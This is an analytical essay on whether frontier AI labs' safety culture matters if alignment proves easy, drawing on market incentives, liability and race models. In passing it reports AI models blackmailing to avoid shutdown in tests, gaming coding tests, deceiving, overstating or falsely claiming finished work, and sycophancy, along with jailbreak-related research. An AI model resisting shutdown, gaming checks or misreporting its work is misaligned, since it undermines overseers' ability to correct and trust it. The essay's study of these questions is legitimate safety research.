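# Whether lab safety culture matters if AI alignment turns out to be easy

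## What would it mean for alignment to be easy, and what is a safety culture?

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to try to do what its developer intends. *Safety culture*, a term from the nuclear industry, means the shared priorities and habits that determine whether people in an organisation act on safety concerns when doing so takes time or money. People usually discuss the two together because many researchers expect alignment to be very hard, and want the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (frontier developers, or labs) to be correspondingly careful. Some people now expect alignment to be easy. They think that existing methods will mostly be enough, and that companies will apply them unprompted because products that misbehave don't sell. If they are right, a lab's internal culture may seem to add little.

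Alignment in this sense, which researchers often call intent alignment, is narrow. A model that faithfully serves a reckless developer counts as aligned, and so does a well-behaved model on a badly guarded server. This is also the kind of alignment the optimists say is succeeding. Adrià Garriga-Alonso wrote in *Alignment will happen by default* (2025) that intent alignment is "basically happening".

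Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, after which it can imitate almost any kind of writer, helpful or not. They then shape how it behaves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make answers with high predicted scores more likely. Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, replaces much of the human labelling with written principles. The model uses the principles to criticise and rewrite its own drafts, and an AI grader uses them to compare answers. With either method, the outcome depends on what people chose to reward or write down, so if labellers prefer confident answers to correct ones, the model will learn to give confident answers.

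Testing and patching come next. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, gives an example in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). In test scenarios, most of the leading models of early 2025 would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. His colleagues made training examples, prompts and scoring data aimed at this kind of fault, and the measured rate of blackmail has been roughly zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025).

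### Grading the difficulty

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, RLHF and Constitutional AI are already largely sufficient, and the main dangers are larger versions of present ones, such as deliberate misuse, along with the effects of automation and shifts in international power. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort could prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, people cannot control AI systems much more capable than themselves and so should not build them.

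Anthropic concluded that its own actions would matter much less in the optimistic case, because catastrophic safety failures would be unlikely whatever it did. It also warned that the worst scenarios might look just like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, so a developer cannot tell from a run of good results which scenario it is in.

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a finer scale with five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. Apollo stands for a vast programme that can succeed with enough money and organisation. P versus NP, a famous open question in computer science, stands for a problem that may need an idea nobody has had yet. Three curves on Olah's graph show how likely different camps think each level of difficulty is. Evan Hubinger writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that if the whole job is to train away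 faults that testers can readily detect, alignment is at the trivial or steam engine end of the scale.

Olah's "steam engine" is an odd label for an easy problem, because boilers kept killing people through much of the nineteenth century, long after engineers had the safety valve. Some readers think the label describes how much effort alignment would take, and others think it describes the type of problem. One commenter on Michael Dickens's *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* took it to mean that today's training and testing methods, or similar ones, would keep working all the way up to superintelligence, with time to try them out first. Hubinger does not expect developers to fail in such a world, but Dickens is much less sure.

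Cleo Nardo, who writes on AI safety, separates how hard the problem is from who will make the effort to solve it, which neither scale does. Nardo sets out three theses about "alignment by default". The strongest is that ordinary training techniques suffice. A weaker one is that techniques alone may fall short, but companies competing to sell useful and reliable products will solve what remains. The weakest adds conventional government action, such as liability law, safety standards and audits. Nardo's rough credences are 15% for techniques, 30% for markets where techniques fall short, and 20% for government where markets fall short, which leaves 35% for a future that needs something more unusual. These figures don't overlap, so Nardo in effect gives 45% to a world where no government has to step in. An earlier essay, *Alignment By Default*, put the chance that deep learning on its existing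 course would end in aligned AI at about 10%.

None of the three theses mentions safety culture, though the strongest implicitly assumes a little of it. Nardo's description of ordinary technique includes labelling the training data as well as one can, which people in a hurry do not do.

### What "easy" can mean

People who call alignment easy may have in mind any of three rather different claims.

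One meaning of "easy" is that alignment cannot fail: any competent attempt to train a useful model also produces an aligned one. A careless lab and a careful lab then get the same result, and culture is irrelevant to misalignment by definition. But competent labs have already trained models that misbehaved. Leike lists Claude Sonnet 3.7, which gamed the tests for its own code; OpenAI's o1 and o3, which often deceived; xAI's Grok 4, which called itself MechaHitler; and early versions of Claude Opus 4, which had the highest rates of deception yet, though Anthropic removed most of the problem before release. He also thinks it would be pretty easy to make an evil Claude that is just as capable as the real one.

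Another claim is that alignment works if the developer follows known steps. Pasteurising milk is easy in this sense. Every dairy knows the required temperature and time, but the milk is still dangerous if somebody skips it.

The remaining claim is that alignment works after ordinary trial and error. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) quotes Garriga-Alonso, who argues that developers can fail many times, learn from each failure as bridge-builders do, and still be all right. His reason is that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, since models are expensive, improve slowly during training and have so far progressed smoothly. But trial and error requires somebody to notice the error, report it, and get it fixed before the next, more powerful version goes out.

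An *easy-alignment world* is one in which known or readily found techniques, correctly applied, are enough to align even very capable systems. This covers both cases where the method is already known and cases where ordinary trial and error finds it. It leaves open who would apply the techniques and why. The definition also leaves out the market, because if an easy world were one in which market pressure is enough to produce aligned systems, culture would add nothing to alignment there by definition. Nardo's market thesis therefore needs its own argument.

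Such a world is plausible, at least for faults that a test can catch. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to find training fixes for ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its rules). Each attempt trained the target model for about half an hour on one chip. The best fixes cut the targeted faults significantly, held up on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, did worse than the agents. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose these faults partly because public benchmarks for them already existed, so the results don't show that agents could fix faults that nobody knows how to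 measure.

### Safety culture

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the phrase "safety culture" in 1986 in a report on the review of the Chernobyl disaster. Others took it up without agreeing on what it meant, and in 1991 the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). A safety culture is the traits and attitudes, in organisations and the people who work there, that ensure safety issues get, "as an overriding priority", the "attention warranted by their significance". The IAEA's current page, also titled *Safety Culture*, widens the subject from nuclear plants to protection and safety in general.

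The group divided safety culture into two parts. The first is the framework that management builds: clear responsibility for safety, enough staff to do the work without undue haste, and an internal unit that scrutinises safety practice and reports to senior managers. The second is how individuals respond to that framework. The group held that good procedures are necessary but fall short when people apply them mechanically, so staff also need judgement and a habit of asking questions. It also held that an operator's policy should make plain that safety overrides production and project schedules if necessary.

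Culture is therefore different from written policy, commercial incentives and regulation, though people confuse it with all three. A lab can publish a *written policy* that it will not release a model that fails a given test, but culture determines whether an engineer who sees a borderline result mentions it, and whether a manager close to a launch wants to hear about it. *Commercial incentives* are pressures from customers, investors, reputation, insurance and existing liability law, and they affect a company whatever its staff believe. *Regulation* is a set of duties that a government imposes and enforces. These categories overlap somewhat. The advisory group counted internal rewards and sanctions among the elements of culture, and it put national legislation at the base of the whole structure because law helps create the climate in which staff take safety seriously.

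Culture is also hard to observe, and nearly every organisation thinks well of its own. The group expected operators to read its account and reply, "But this is what we do already", so it looked for visible signs and drew up a long series of questions with which an organisation could examine itself. Independent signs also matter because it is circular to infer a good culture from a clean record and then credit the clean record to the good culture. Defining easy alignment by the success of markets is circular in the same way.

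### Where expert opinion stands

People need some idea of how significant a problem is to give it the attention it warrants. Well-informed people disagree widely about alignment, although several have become more hopeful.

Garriga-Alonso is among those more confident that alignment is easy. He told Transformer that he left his AI safety job in December 2025 because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Part of his evidence is an experiment in which a model playing a stock trader broke insider-trading rules under pressure, but almost never did so once its instructions strongly discouraged it. Commenters on his essay objected. One noted that, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible coding tasks 35% of the time even when told to report the problem instead. Transformer also reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's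 Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. In an interview with Vals, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism* (2026), he still called the remaining risk unacceptable.

Leike says he has never been more optimistic, but he describes present work as alignment "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Hubinger, his colleague at Anthropic, makes a similar point but is less optimistic. He thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. The misaligned ones have been easy to catch so far, often because they wrote out their bad intentions, but he thinks a problem on the scale of Apollo remains very possible once models hide their motives better or do work too complex for people to check.

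Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, does not accept that even current models are well aligned. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), he reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. He disagrees with Hubinger probably in part because he runs the models for long stretches on difficult tasks whose results are hard to check. He says these problems are much less common in ordinary programming. He gave about a 70% chance that these particular faults would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought similar ones very likely to persist on the tasks that are hardest to check. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, takes a position between the two, judging that more capable models have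 also been better aligned, but that alignment has not improved fast enough to match the rising stakes.

Alignment could plausibly be easy, but nobody has established that it is. Even the optimists on this list assume continued effort. Garriga-Alonso wants developers to keep doing "all the obvious things". Leike writes that knowing how to solve the problem is not enough, because somebody still has to do the work.

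A lab might do that work for money alone, which sets a demanding test for safety culture. It has to add something to what a profit-seeking company would do anyway. Using RLHF doesn't meet this test, because a raw text predictor makes a poor assistant and even a company with no interest in safety would want to fix that. Anthropic describes techniques of this kind as often economically valuable. Safety culture makes a difference when people inside a company avoid failures that pressure from customers, investors, insurers and the courts would not prevent: skipping a known step, leaving a model open to theft, tolerating misuse or releasing a system with too little testing.

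## Why might commercial incentives alone produce aligned systems?

If an AI assistant summarises a contract and includes a clause that isn't in it, the product is faulty, whether or not anyone calls the fault misalignment, and the company has to fix it to keep the customer. Nicholas Decker's July 2026 blog post, *AI Alignment is the Default*, makes an extreme version of this argument, claiming that an aligned AI "is simply a capable one". Decker sees no difference in kind between training a model to write working code and training it not to kill people. In his view, alignment research becomes ordinary product work, in which engineers find and patch particular bugs.

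Human-feedback training is a good example, since companies pay its large upfront cost to get a better product. Nathan Labenz volunteered to test an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained purely to be helpful, and he found it completely amoral. It once recommended targeted assassination as the best way to slow AI progress. OpenAI would have struggled to sell that model to a bank. Before the public release, OpenAI used more human-feedback training to curb such behaviour.

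More capable models are not automatically better behaved, though. The research group FAR.AI found that, without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to jailbreak, although they did learn more from each example of that training. The commercial argument therefore depends on companies always wanting to pay for safety training.

Decker compares this work to aviation safety. Nobody has a grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. When investigators find that metal fatigue broke an engine, inspections follow and that cause of crashes goes away. Engineers also test in advance, build in redundancy and watch for early signs of trouble. But in Decker's example somebody mandates the engine inspections, which is usually a regulator's job. The comparison is therefore a good argument for patching faults as they appear, but a weaker one for leaving the patching to the market.

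### Customers, rivals and early failures

A broader version of the argument covers the values of AI systems as well as their bugs. Companies that ignore what customers want lose business to companies that don't, and this pressure, together with the law, already helped shape how GPT-4 behaved. Proponents expect AI to keep improving in small steps, without a single "first" general AI whose makers choose its values by themselves, so they see no point at which customers would stop mattering. They conclude that if researchers solve the technical problem, the character of the people who run the labs will matter much less than market structure and the law.

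The argument from commercial incentives directly challenges the value of safety culture because it assumes that alignment is solvable. But it relies on law as well as on customers. Its supporters also concede that training AI is so expensive that a few very large firms may dominate, making it hard for rivals to unseat a firm that behaved badly.

Customer complaints can only help correct faults that show up while they are still small, and Garriga-Alonso thinks AI faults do show up early. Models that cheat on coding tasks tend to recognize that they are cheating and admit it when asked, and each release seems to cheat less than the one before. He also cites Cundy and Gleave (2025), who trained lie detectors on a model's internal activity and then rewarded the model for passing them. The rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%, and the detectors kept working even though nobody updated them during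 training. Each generation of models can also help supervise the next, which will be only a little smarter. If today's models are aligned and every generation can check its successor, alignment carries forward indefinitely. He accepts that the real process could be less stable.

Readers disputed Garriga-Alonso's starting point. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a long PDF and received invented ones, then got more inventions after insisting on real quotations. Garriga-Alonso tried the same file. The free version told him that it couldn't read the document, while the paid version gave a very short quotation that was genuine but didn't come from reading the file. He counted this as some evidence against his view. A commenter from OpenAI offered to report the problem internally, but the reader doubted that the company would do more than patch that one case. Customer pressure often works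 this way, with a user finding the fault only by checking the output, the complaint reaching somebody at the company, and the people there deciding what to do about it.

### Taxes and windfalls

A company needs a stronger push to adopt a safer method when the method has a higher *alignment tax*, which is the extra money, extra time or loss of performance involved in making a system aligned rather than merely useful. For example, training a model to behave predictably in strange situations can make it slightly worse in everyday ones. A company that cares only about ordinary use also has little reason to look for hidden behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

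An *alignment windfall*, the opposite of an alignment tax, occurs when work that helps with alignment also raises profits, say within a year. Human-feedback training was one. Tools that let engineers see inside a model may be another, since they help with debugging as well as detecting deception. A company with no interest in safety will still do the safe thing if it knows that doing so brings a windfall. It may not know, because young companies tend to plan only a month or two ahead, and a company that finds a windfall has a reason to keep it secret from its rivals.

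A recent improvement in honesty at OpenAI seems to have had no obvious drawback. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, reports a "hallucination rate": of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the share on which it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92%, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 51%. A developer can always lower this rate by making a model more reluctant to answer, but the model then gives fewer correct answers too. Astra's accuracy instead rose by four points. Astra also launched at two and a half times its predecessor's price per token (the chunks of text by which companies bill), but it was more capable in other ways too, so outsiders can't tell what the improvement in honesty cost.

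Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei told students that "it's actually really good for business to be safe" and that most businesses don't want unsafe models, according to The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility*. But she acknowledged a newer tension over how fast to deploy models as they grow more capable.

Even if alignment is easy, fixes take time to test, which can delay a release. Decker writes that only a company with market power can hold back a release to patch problems, and he would rather have a monopoly than a race. He also says that the current leaders are reasonably concerned with safety, but that nobody should take this for granted. His case therefore relies on the attitudes of the people in charge, which commercial incentives were supposed to make unimportant. It is also hard to reconcile with the argument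 from competition, because rivals will take customers from a company that releases late as well as from one that is careless.

### When customer pressure is enough

A little arithmetic shows where easiness helps. Suppose a fix costs *C*. Customers or courts have a probability *p* of discovering the fault, and discovery would cost the company *L* in lost sales and damages. A company that cares only about profit will make the fix when

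*C* < *p* × *L*.

If the discovery of a fault would cost a company $50 million and the fix costs $1 million, the company will fix it when it sees more than a 2% chance of discovery. If the fix costs only $10,000, a 0.02% chance is enough. Easy alignment lowers the cost of fixes, sometimes enormously, and so makes many more faults profitable to fix. It doesn't change the chance of discovery or the loss that would follow. If customers will never notice a fault, or the damage falls on people who can't make the company pay, even a very cheap fix loses money.

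Commercial incentives are enough to produce aligned systems when buyers can see a fault, the harm falls on the buyer or the seller, the fix is cheap, and there is time to make it before the damage becomes serious.

If alignment turns out to be easy, fixes will almost certainly be cheap, as they were for Chen and colleagues' AI agents. Some known techniques will still require careful labelling or a postponed launch, but none will cost so much that a company has to choose between alignment and survival.

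Garriga-Alonso's critics mostly worry that a much more capable model will behave well until it can get away with something worse, and that developers won't get a second try. Assuming that alignment is easy puts most of this worry aside, but it helps less with the time customers take to respond to a fault. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026), published by VentureBeat, reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47% said that their company had replaced the model inside a working application during the past year. Of those, 70% had needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 45% either had to rework the application because performance dropped or went back to the old model. Companies can and do leave a supplier, but switching takes enough work that they will put up with a moderate fault for a while.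 A new leading model arrives every few months, so by the time revenue falls, the developer may already be selling the next one.

An assistant that ignores half of its instructions mostly harms the person using it, but other faults harm third parties. *L* includes harm to third parties only if the law adds it, and making alignment easier doesn't change that.

Visibility is the most doubtful of the four conditions. Anyone can catch an invented quotation by looking it up, but when a coding agent leaves one function unfinished and reports success, only someone who reads the code will notice, and people use agents partly to avoid reading the code. Perhaps a few hundred people in the world could follow a technical argument that one family of models is aligned and another isn't. Buyers can rely on others to check for them, as they do with medicines, but only if someone publishes figures that buyers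 can trust and compare.

Those figures can be hard to interpret. On the day OpenAI launched Astra, Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that the model's reported hallucination rate had changed from 4.2% to 2% within a few hours, and its predecessor's from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that users could make meaningful comparisons. A buyer who saw 2% there and 51% from Artificial Analysis would have to work out that the companies had run different tests, and that the 51% is calculated only from questions the model didn't get right.

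Companies may also prefer not to mention safety to their customers. Gioino (2026) recounts in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* that airlines almost never advertise their safety. By the 1930s they were keeping mountains, night flights and maintenance work out of their advertisements, because these might make people think of crashing. So the industry that Decker takes as his model got safer without openly competing for passengers on safety. Gioino makes an exception for corporate buyers of AI, whom Anthropic's talk of catastrophic risk seems to have reassured.

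### Looking aligned and being aligned

Critics of the commercial argument often say that customers reward a model for appearing to do what they want, whether or not it does. Developers then have a reason to train away embarrassing behaviour but little reason to study deception that customers won't notice. There is some evidence that polish affects which models users choose. In a blind comparison, *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) found that users consistently chose models whose writing rated above average on an index of aesthetic qualities. This doesn't show that they would choose a well-written wrong answer over a plainly written right one.

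The objection has two parts, and easy alignment removes only one of them. One of Decker's readers replied that when developers train a capable model to behave, they can't tell whether they have changed its goals or only taught it what they expect to see. If that is true, a company might pay for real alignment and get an imitation. If alignment is easy, the reader's claim is false, or at least doesn't matter much, because the known techniques produce real alignment when people apply them correctly.

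But applying alignment techniques correctly costs more than applying them sloppily, and customers may not be able to tell the results apart. Suppose a developer can hire labellers who check every claim in an answer or labellers who go by whether the answer sounds right. The careful labels cost several times as much. Both models will sound equally good in a demonstration, and the difference will show only when a customer relies on an answer that nobody has checked. The developer knows how to build the better model, but customers may not pay the extra cost.

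### Do buyers pay for reliability?

In 2025, commercial pressure did not stop several companies from releasing models that plainly misreported their own work. Users complained but kept using them because they were also among the most capable models on sale. One writer took this as evidence against relying on customers, and admitted switching to these models too, but still expected companies to reduce the kinds of lying that people notice every day. OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o that year, which suggests that complaints can work.

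Managers at large companies say they care more about the quality of an AI platform's outputs than about its cost. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) asked 3,003 American managers in July what matters when they decide whether to keep or change a platform. At companies with 5,000 or more employees, 78% called accuracy and quality of outputs very important, the highest share for any factor. Total cost ranked eighth of twelve, at 52%. Among the largest companies that had changed their set-up in the past year, 49% gave better quality or performance as a major reason and 22% gave lower cost. The importance ratings may overstate how much managers care about accuracy, since few would tell a pollster that it is unimportant.

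Spending data partly support the idea that customers will pay more for better models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of traffic through the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only about 0.5–0.7% more use. It concluded that customers pay extra for models they trust with important work. Because the study compares different models, it can't show what would happen if a single company cut its prices. By August, spending on Anthropic's flagship had levelled off as cheaper models proved good enough, according to Landymore's *Nobody Wants Anthropic's Best AI Model Anymore* (2026). The spending data also don't separate what a model can do from how honestly it reports what it did, so people who pay more for a better model may be paying entirely for its capabilities.

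The published hallucination rates allow a rough test of whether buyers care strongly about guessing. If they did, OpenAI should have lost customers while it was selling GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a rate of 92%, and won them back after Astra brought the rate down to 51%. Data from Ramp, a corporate card provider that tracks American businesses' purchases on its cards, don't show this pattern. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reported in August, before Astra came out, that OpenAI was already recovering. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reported that in October, with Astra on sale, the share of Ramp's businesses that paid OpenAI stayed flat at 40.6%, while Anthropic's share rose by 1.1 percentage points to 44.8%. However, spending on tokens grew slightly faster at OpenAI, by 2.1% against 0.5% at Anthropic.

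This is weak evidence in either direction. Astra's price and ability changed at the same time as it became less prone to guessing, and two months is a short time for companies that need weeks to switch. The result may also depend on how success is measured. In *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, Marshall (2026) analysed VentureBeat's August survey, which asked companies which platform they mainly used to run AI agents. OpenAI led Anthropic by 33% to 11%. Engineering teams also account for 72% of the spending that Kharazian could assign to a department. Programmers can often check code by running it, so they may not mind much if a model tends to guess at obscure facts.

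Buyers want a model that knows a lot and also admits what it doesn't know, so a sensible buyer wouldn't simply pick the model with the lowest hallucination rate. The lowest on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, at 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that nobody would choose for its knowledge. Artificial Analysis combines both qualities in a score that rises with correct answers and falls with wrong ones. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models scored just above zero. By September 2026 the leader, a version of Astra, scored 44, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was one point behind.

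So developers reduced a fault that somebody had measured and published, and did so within a year. Customers may have influenced this less than the managers' answers suggest. A company might also want to lead a public ranking, or its researchers might dislike shipping a model that makes things up.

*Demand for LLMs* (2025) found, using OpenRouter data, that new models win users quickly but that the most capable one doesn't take the whole market. Different models appeal to different users, and a company without the best model can still charge a markup. This leaves room for a developer that specialises in reliability, even if only some customers want it. Careless developers may also find customers, so competition won't necessarily drive them out of business.

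Commercial incentives work best on faults that paying users often encounter, recognise and suffer from themselves, such as ignored instructions, needless refusals or code that doesn't run. If alignment is easy, a company that cares only about money will probably fix these about as well as a conscientious one, so safety culture adds little. The incentive is weaker when an agent overstates what it finished on a long task, because the customer suffers but may never find out why. A company will act on that kind of fault if an outside tester publishes it or if people inside the company decide to look for it. A profit-seeking company has no reason to fix faults that customers can't see or that hurt somebody else, even if the fix is cheap.

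## Where do commercial incentives fall short, even when safety is cheap?

In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars because a brake fault could make them slower to stop. The repair mattered to the cars' owners, but also to pedestrians and other drivers who weren't Volkswagen's customers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses this case to explain why AI companies may spend too little on safety. A company that hurts its customers loses their business, but harm to strangers costs it money only through courts, regulators and bad publicity.

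Economists call this kind of harm an *externality*. It falls on people outside a transaction, so the price doesn't include it. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who wrote a free-market textbook, illustrates this with a noisy bakery. Customers may all prefer quiet bakeries, but a bakery that spends nothing on soundproofing can charge less for bread, and one customer's purchase doesn't affect the noise. A few neighbours can bargain with the baker, but a whole city breathing the bakery's smoke can't, so it needs a government. If the smoke spreads around the world, many governments need to agree.

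AI can cause harm on any of these scales. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a system that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, causing them psychological and social harm. The paying user has no reason to complain, because they got what they asked for.

### Aligned with whom?

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two kinds of alignment. *Direct alignment* means that a system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever this does to other people. *Social alignment* means that its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The operator is whoever creates, runs and controls the system, so direct alignment is close to the intent alignment that optimists expect to be easy.

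In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network, and it makes its users more politically polarised. If this dismays Mark, the system has failed at direct alignment, because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on, the same system, with the same effects, is doing what he wants, and the failure is one of social alignment. Better alignment techniques would help in the first case but not in the second, where they might only make the system more effective.

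Markets supply direct alignment more readily because the person who suffers from a failure is usually the person paying. Korinek and Balwit also describe Ted, who wants a fair résumé-screening tool and so leaves race out of its data. The tool still learns to discriminate, using names, addresses and schools. Ted would willingly buy a better tool because this one doesn't do what he wanted. Social alignment requires a buyer who will pay for other people's benefit, or a law that makes the buyer care.

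Disagreement over values is a poor excuse for ignoring a catastrophe, because people broadly agree about saving lives. Companies can reasonably reply that nobody has told them what society wants. People disagree, and majority votes can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Korinek and Balwit therefore ask only that AI systems respect the choices on which society broadly agrees. They also don't want to eliminate every externality, since a system that displaces some jobs may still be worth having.

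If the operator were a perfect altruist who correctly judged what other people wanted, direct alignment would produce social alignment too. Real companies are somewhere between perfect altruism and pure selfishness. Askell and her co-authors treat companies as purely profit-driven in most of their analysis, but only as a kind of worst case. They don't find this plausible, because people who care about others run these companies and work in them. They also warn that treating companies as though they care only about profit can be self-fulfilling. A safety culture can therefore matter even if alignment is easy, because it can lead a company to take into account harms that its customers ignore.

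### A company can only lose what it has

Courts can turn an externality into an ordinary cost by making the company pay damages, but only up to the amount the company can pay. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, calls a party *judgment-proof* when it can't pay the full damages it is liable for. The threat of a lawsuit then deters too little, and the victims bear the rest of the loss.

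Dean Ball, a policy writer who has since joined OpenAI (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*), applied this argument to Anthropic in 2026. In a statement that Baker (2026) quotes in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, Ball imagines an attacker using one of Anthropic's models for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. He puts Anthropic's value at $800 billion, so a lawsuit for the full amount would take the company far past insolvency. Ball concludes that companies have "little incentive" to avoid such catastrophes if doing so has real costs today.

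The model in Ball's example does what its user tells it to, so his argument doesn't depend on AI systems turning against people. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he discussed why he thinks a superintelligence is fairly unlikely to become humanity's enemy.

Baker thinks that "little incentive" goes too far, because the risk of losing the whole company is a strong reason to be careful. But that reason stops getting stronger once the damages are large enough to bankrupt the company. Baker assumes that a company worth $800 billion would be bankrupt after paying about $400 billion, because much of its value is goodwill, which would vanish in a disaster. It therefore has the same incentive to avoid a $5 trillion accident as a $400 billion one.

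A company's incentive to prevent an accident therefore depends heavily on the accident's size. Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. Baker's hypothetical company could pay for damage on the scale of Katrina, and if it expected courts to make it do so, it would have the right incentive to prevent such an accident. It could pay for only a fortieth of the pandemic's cost. A start-up with $50 million would be judgment-proof at much smaller losses than either. Various proposals would make companies bear more of these losses by changing liability law or requiring insurance, but under existing law companies still don't bear losses beyond what they can pay.

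### How much does cheap safety help?

Some made-up figures, adapted from Baker's, illustrate how this gap changes as safety gets cheaper. Suppose an accident would cost society $5 trillion and the company at most $400 billion. If the company spends nothing on prevention, the probability of the accident is 1 in 10,000. Society's expected loss is then $500 million, and the company's is at most $40 million.

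A $5 trillion loss is enormous but not absurd for a catastrophe. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). At that value, half a million deaths would cost $5 trillion, even without property damage.

Now suppose that spending *x* on safety multiplies the probability of the accident by exp(−*x*/*s*). Each additional *s* dollars removes about 63% of the remaining risk, so a small *s* means safety is cheap. The company will keep spending until another dollar saves it less than a dollar of expected loss. If *s* is $10 million, it stops at *s* × ln(40/10), or $13.9 million. By then its own expected loss is $10 million, but society's is still $125 million. If the company counted everyone's losses, it would spend *s* × ln(500/10), or $39.1 million, and leave society with an expected loss of $10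 million.

Making safety ten times cheaper reduces all the expected losses by a factor of ten:

| Cost of safety (*s*) | Company's best spending | Society's expected loss after it | Society's best spending | Society's expected loss after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $13.9 million | $125 million | $39.1 million | $10 million |
| $1 million | $3.7 million | $12.5 million | $6.2 million | $1 million |

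This result partly supports the market view. The excess loss falls from $115 million to $11.5 million, and would eventually become too small to worry about if safety became cheaper still. But the company still leaves 12.5 times as much risk as it should. Cheaper safety can't change that ratio, because it is $5 trillion divided by $400 billion.

Commercial incentives do worse when safety is very expensive. If *s* were $40 million or more, the company would spend nothing, although society would want some spending until *s* reached $500 million. Easy alignment helps most when it lowers the price of a precaution enough that the company goes from buying none of it to buying some.

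The constant ratio also depends on every extra dollar reducing the risk a little further. If a single fix removed the danger completely, the company would buy it at any price below $40 million, and society would want it at any price below $500 million. If the fix cost $1 million, the company would buy it and there would be no gap. The gap therefore depends largely on whether safety is a one-time fix or a level of care that a company has to choose. Patching a known fault may be close to a one-time fix. Guarding a model against thieves, watching for misuse and searching for undiscovered faults are closer to a level of care, because a company can always do a bit more and will be tempted to stop early.

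Even weak concern for other people can make a difference. Suppose the company's leaders weigh harm to outsiders a tenth as heavily as their own losses. With *s* at $10 million, they would spend $21.5 million instead of $13.9 million, and society's expected loss would fall from $125 million to $58 million. The additional $7.6 million is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions.

Mild concern about safety is less likely to motivate a precaution that requires a large sacrifice. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes a person deciding whether to call off the largest AI project to date, which they think has a 1% chance of being the one that threatens humanity. They value humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as their career. By their own values, calling off the project is worth less than a tenth of a career, but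 it would be a huge blow to their own. They may also expect somebody else to go ahead anyway, which makes stopping look even less worthwhile.

### Racing to be first

The company in these calculations has no rivals. With rivals, another week of testing may cost it far more than the testers' wages.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). This *s* is unrelated to the cost of safety in the earlier example. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's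 success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. If *e* is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. However, it would have won one race in *n* anyway, and in those races it now has an extra chance *ε* of causing a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

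*s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If *μ* is at least *en*, cutting corners doesn't pay, and every team chooses complete safety.

With five teams, maximum enmity and *μ* equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the race ends in disaster 80% of the time. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to 60%. With half the enmity and only two teams, the risk disappears.

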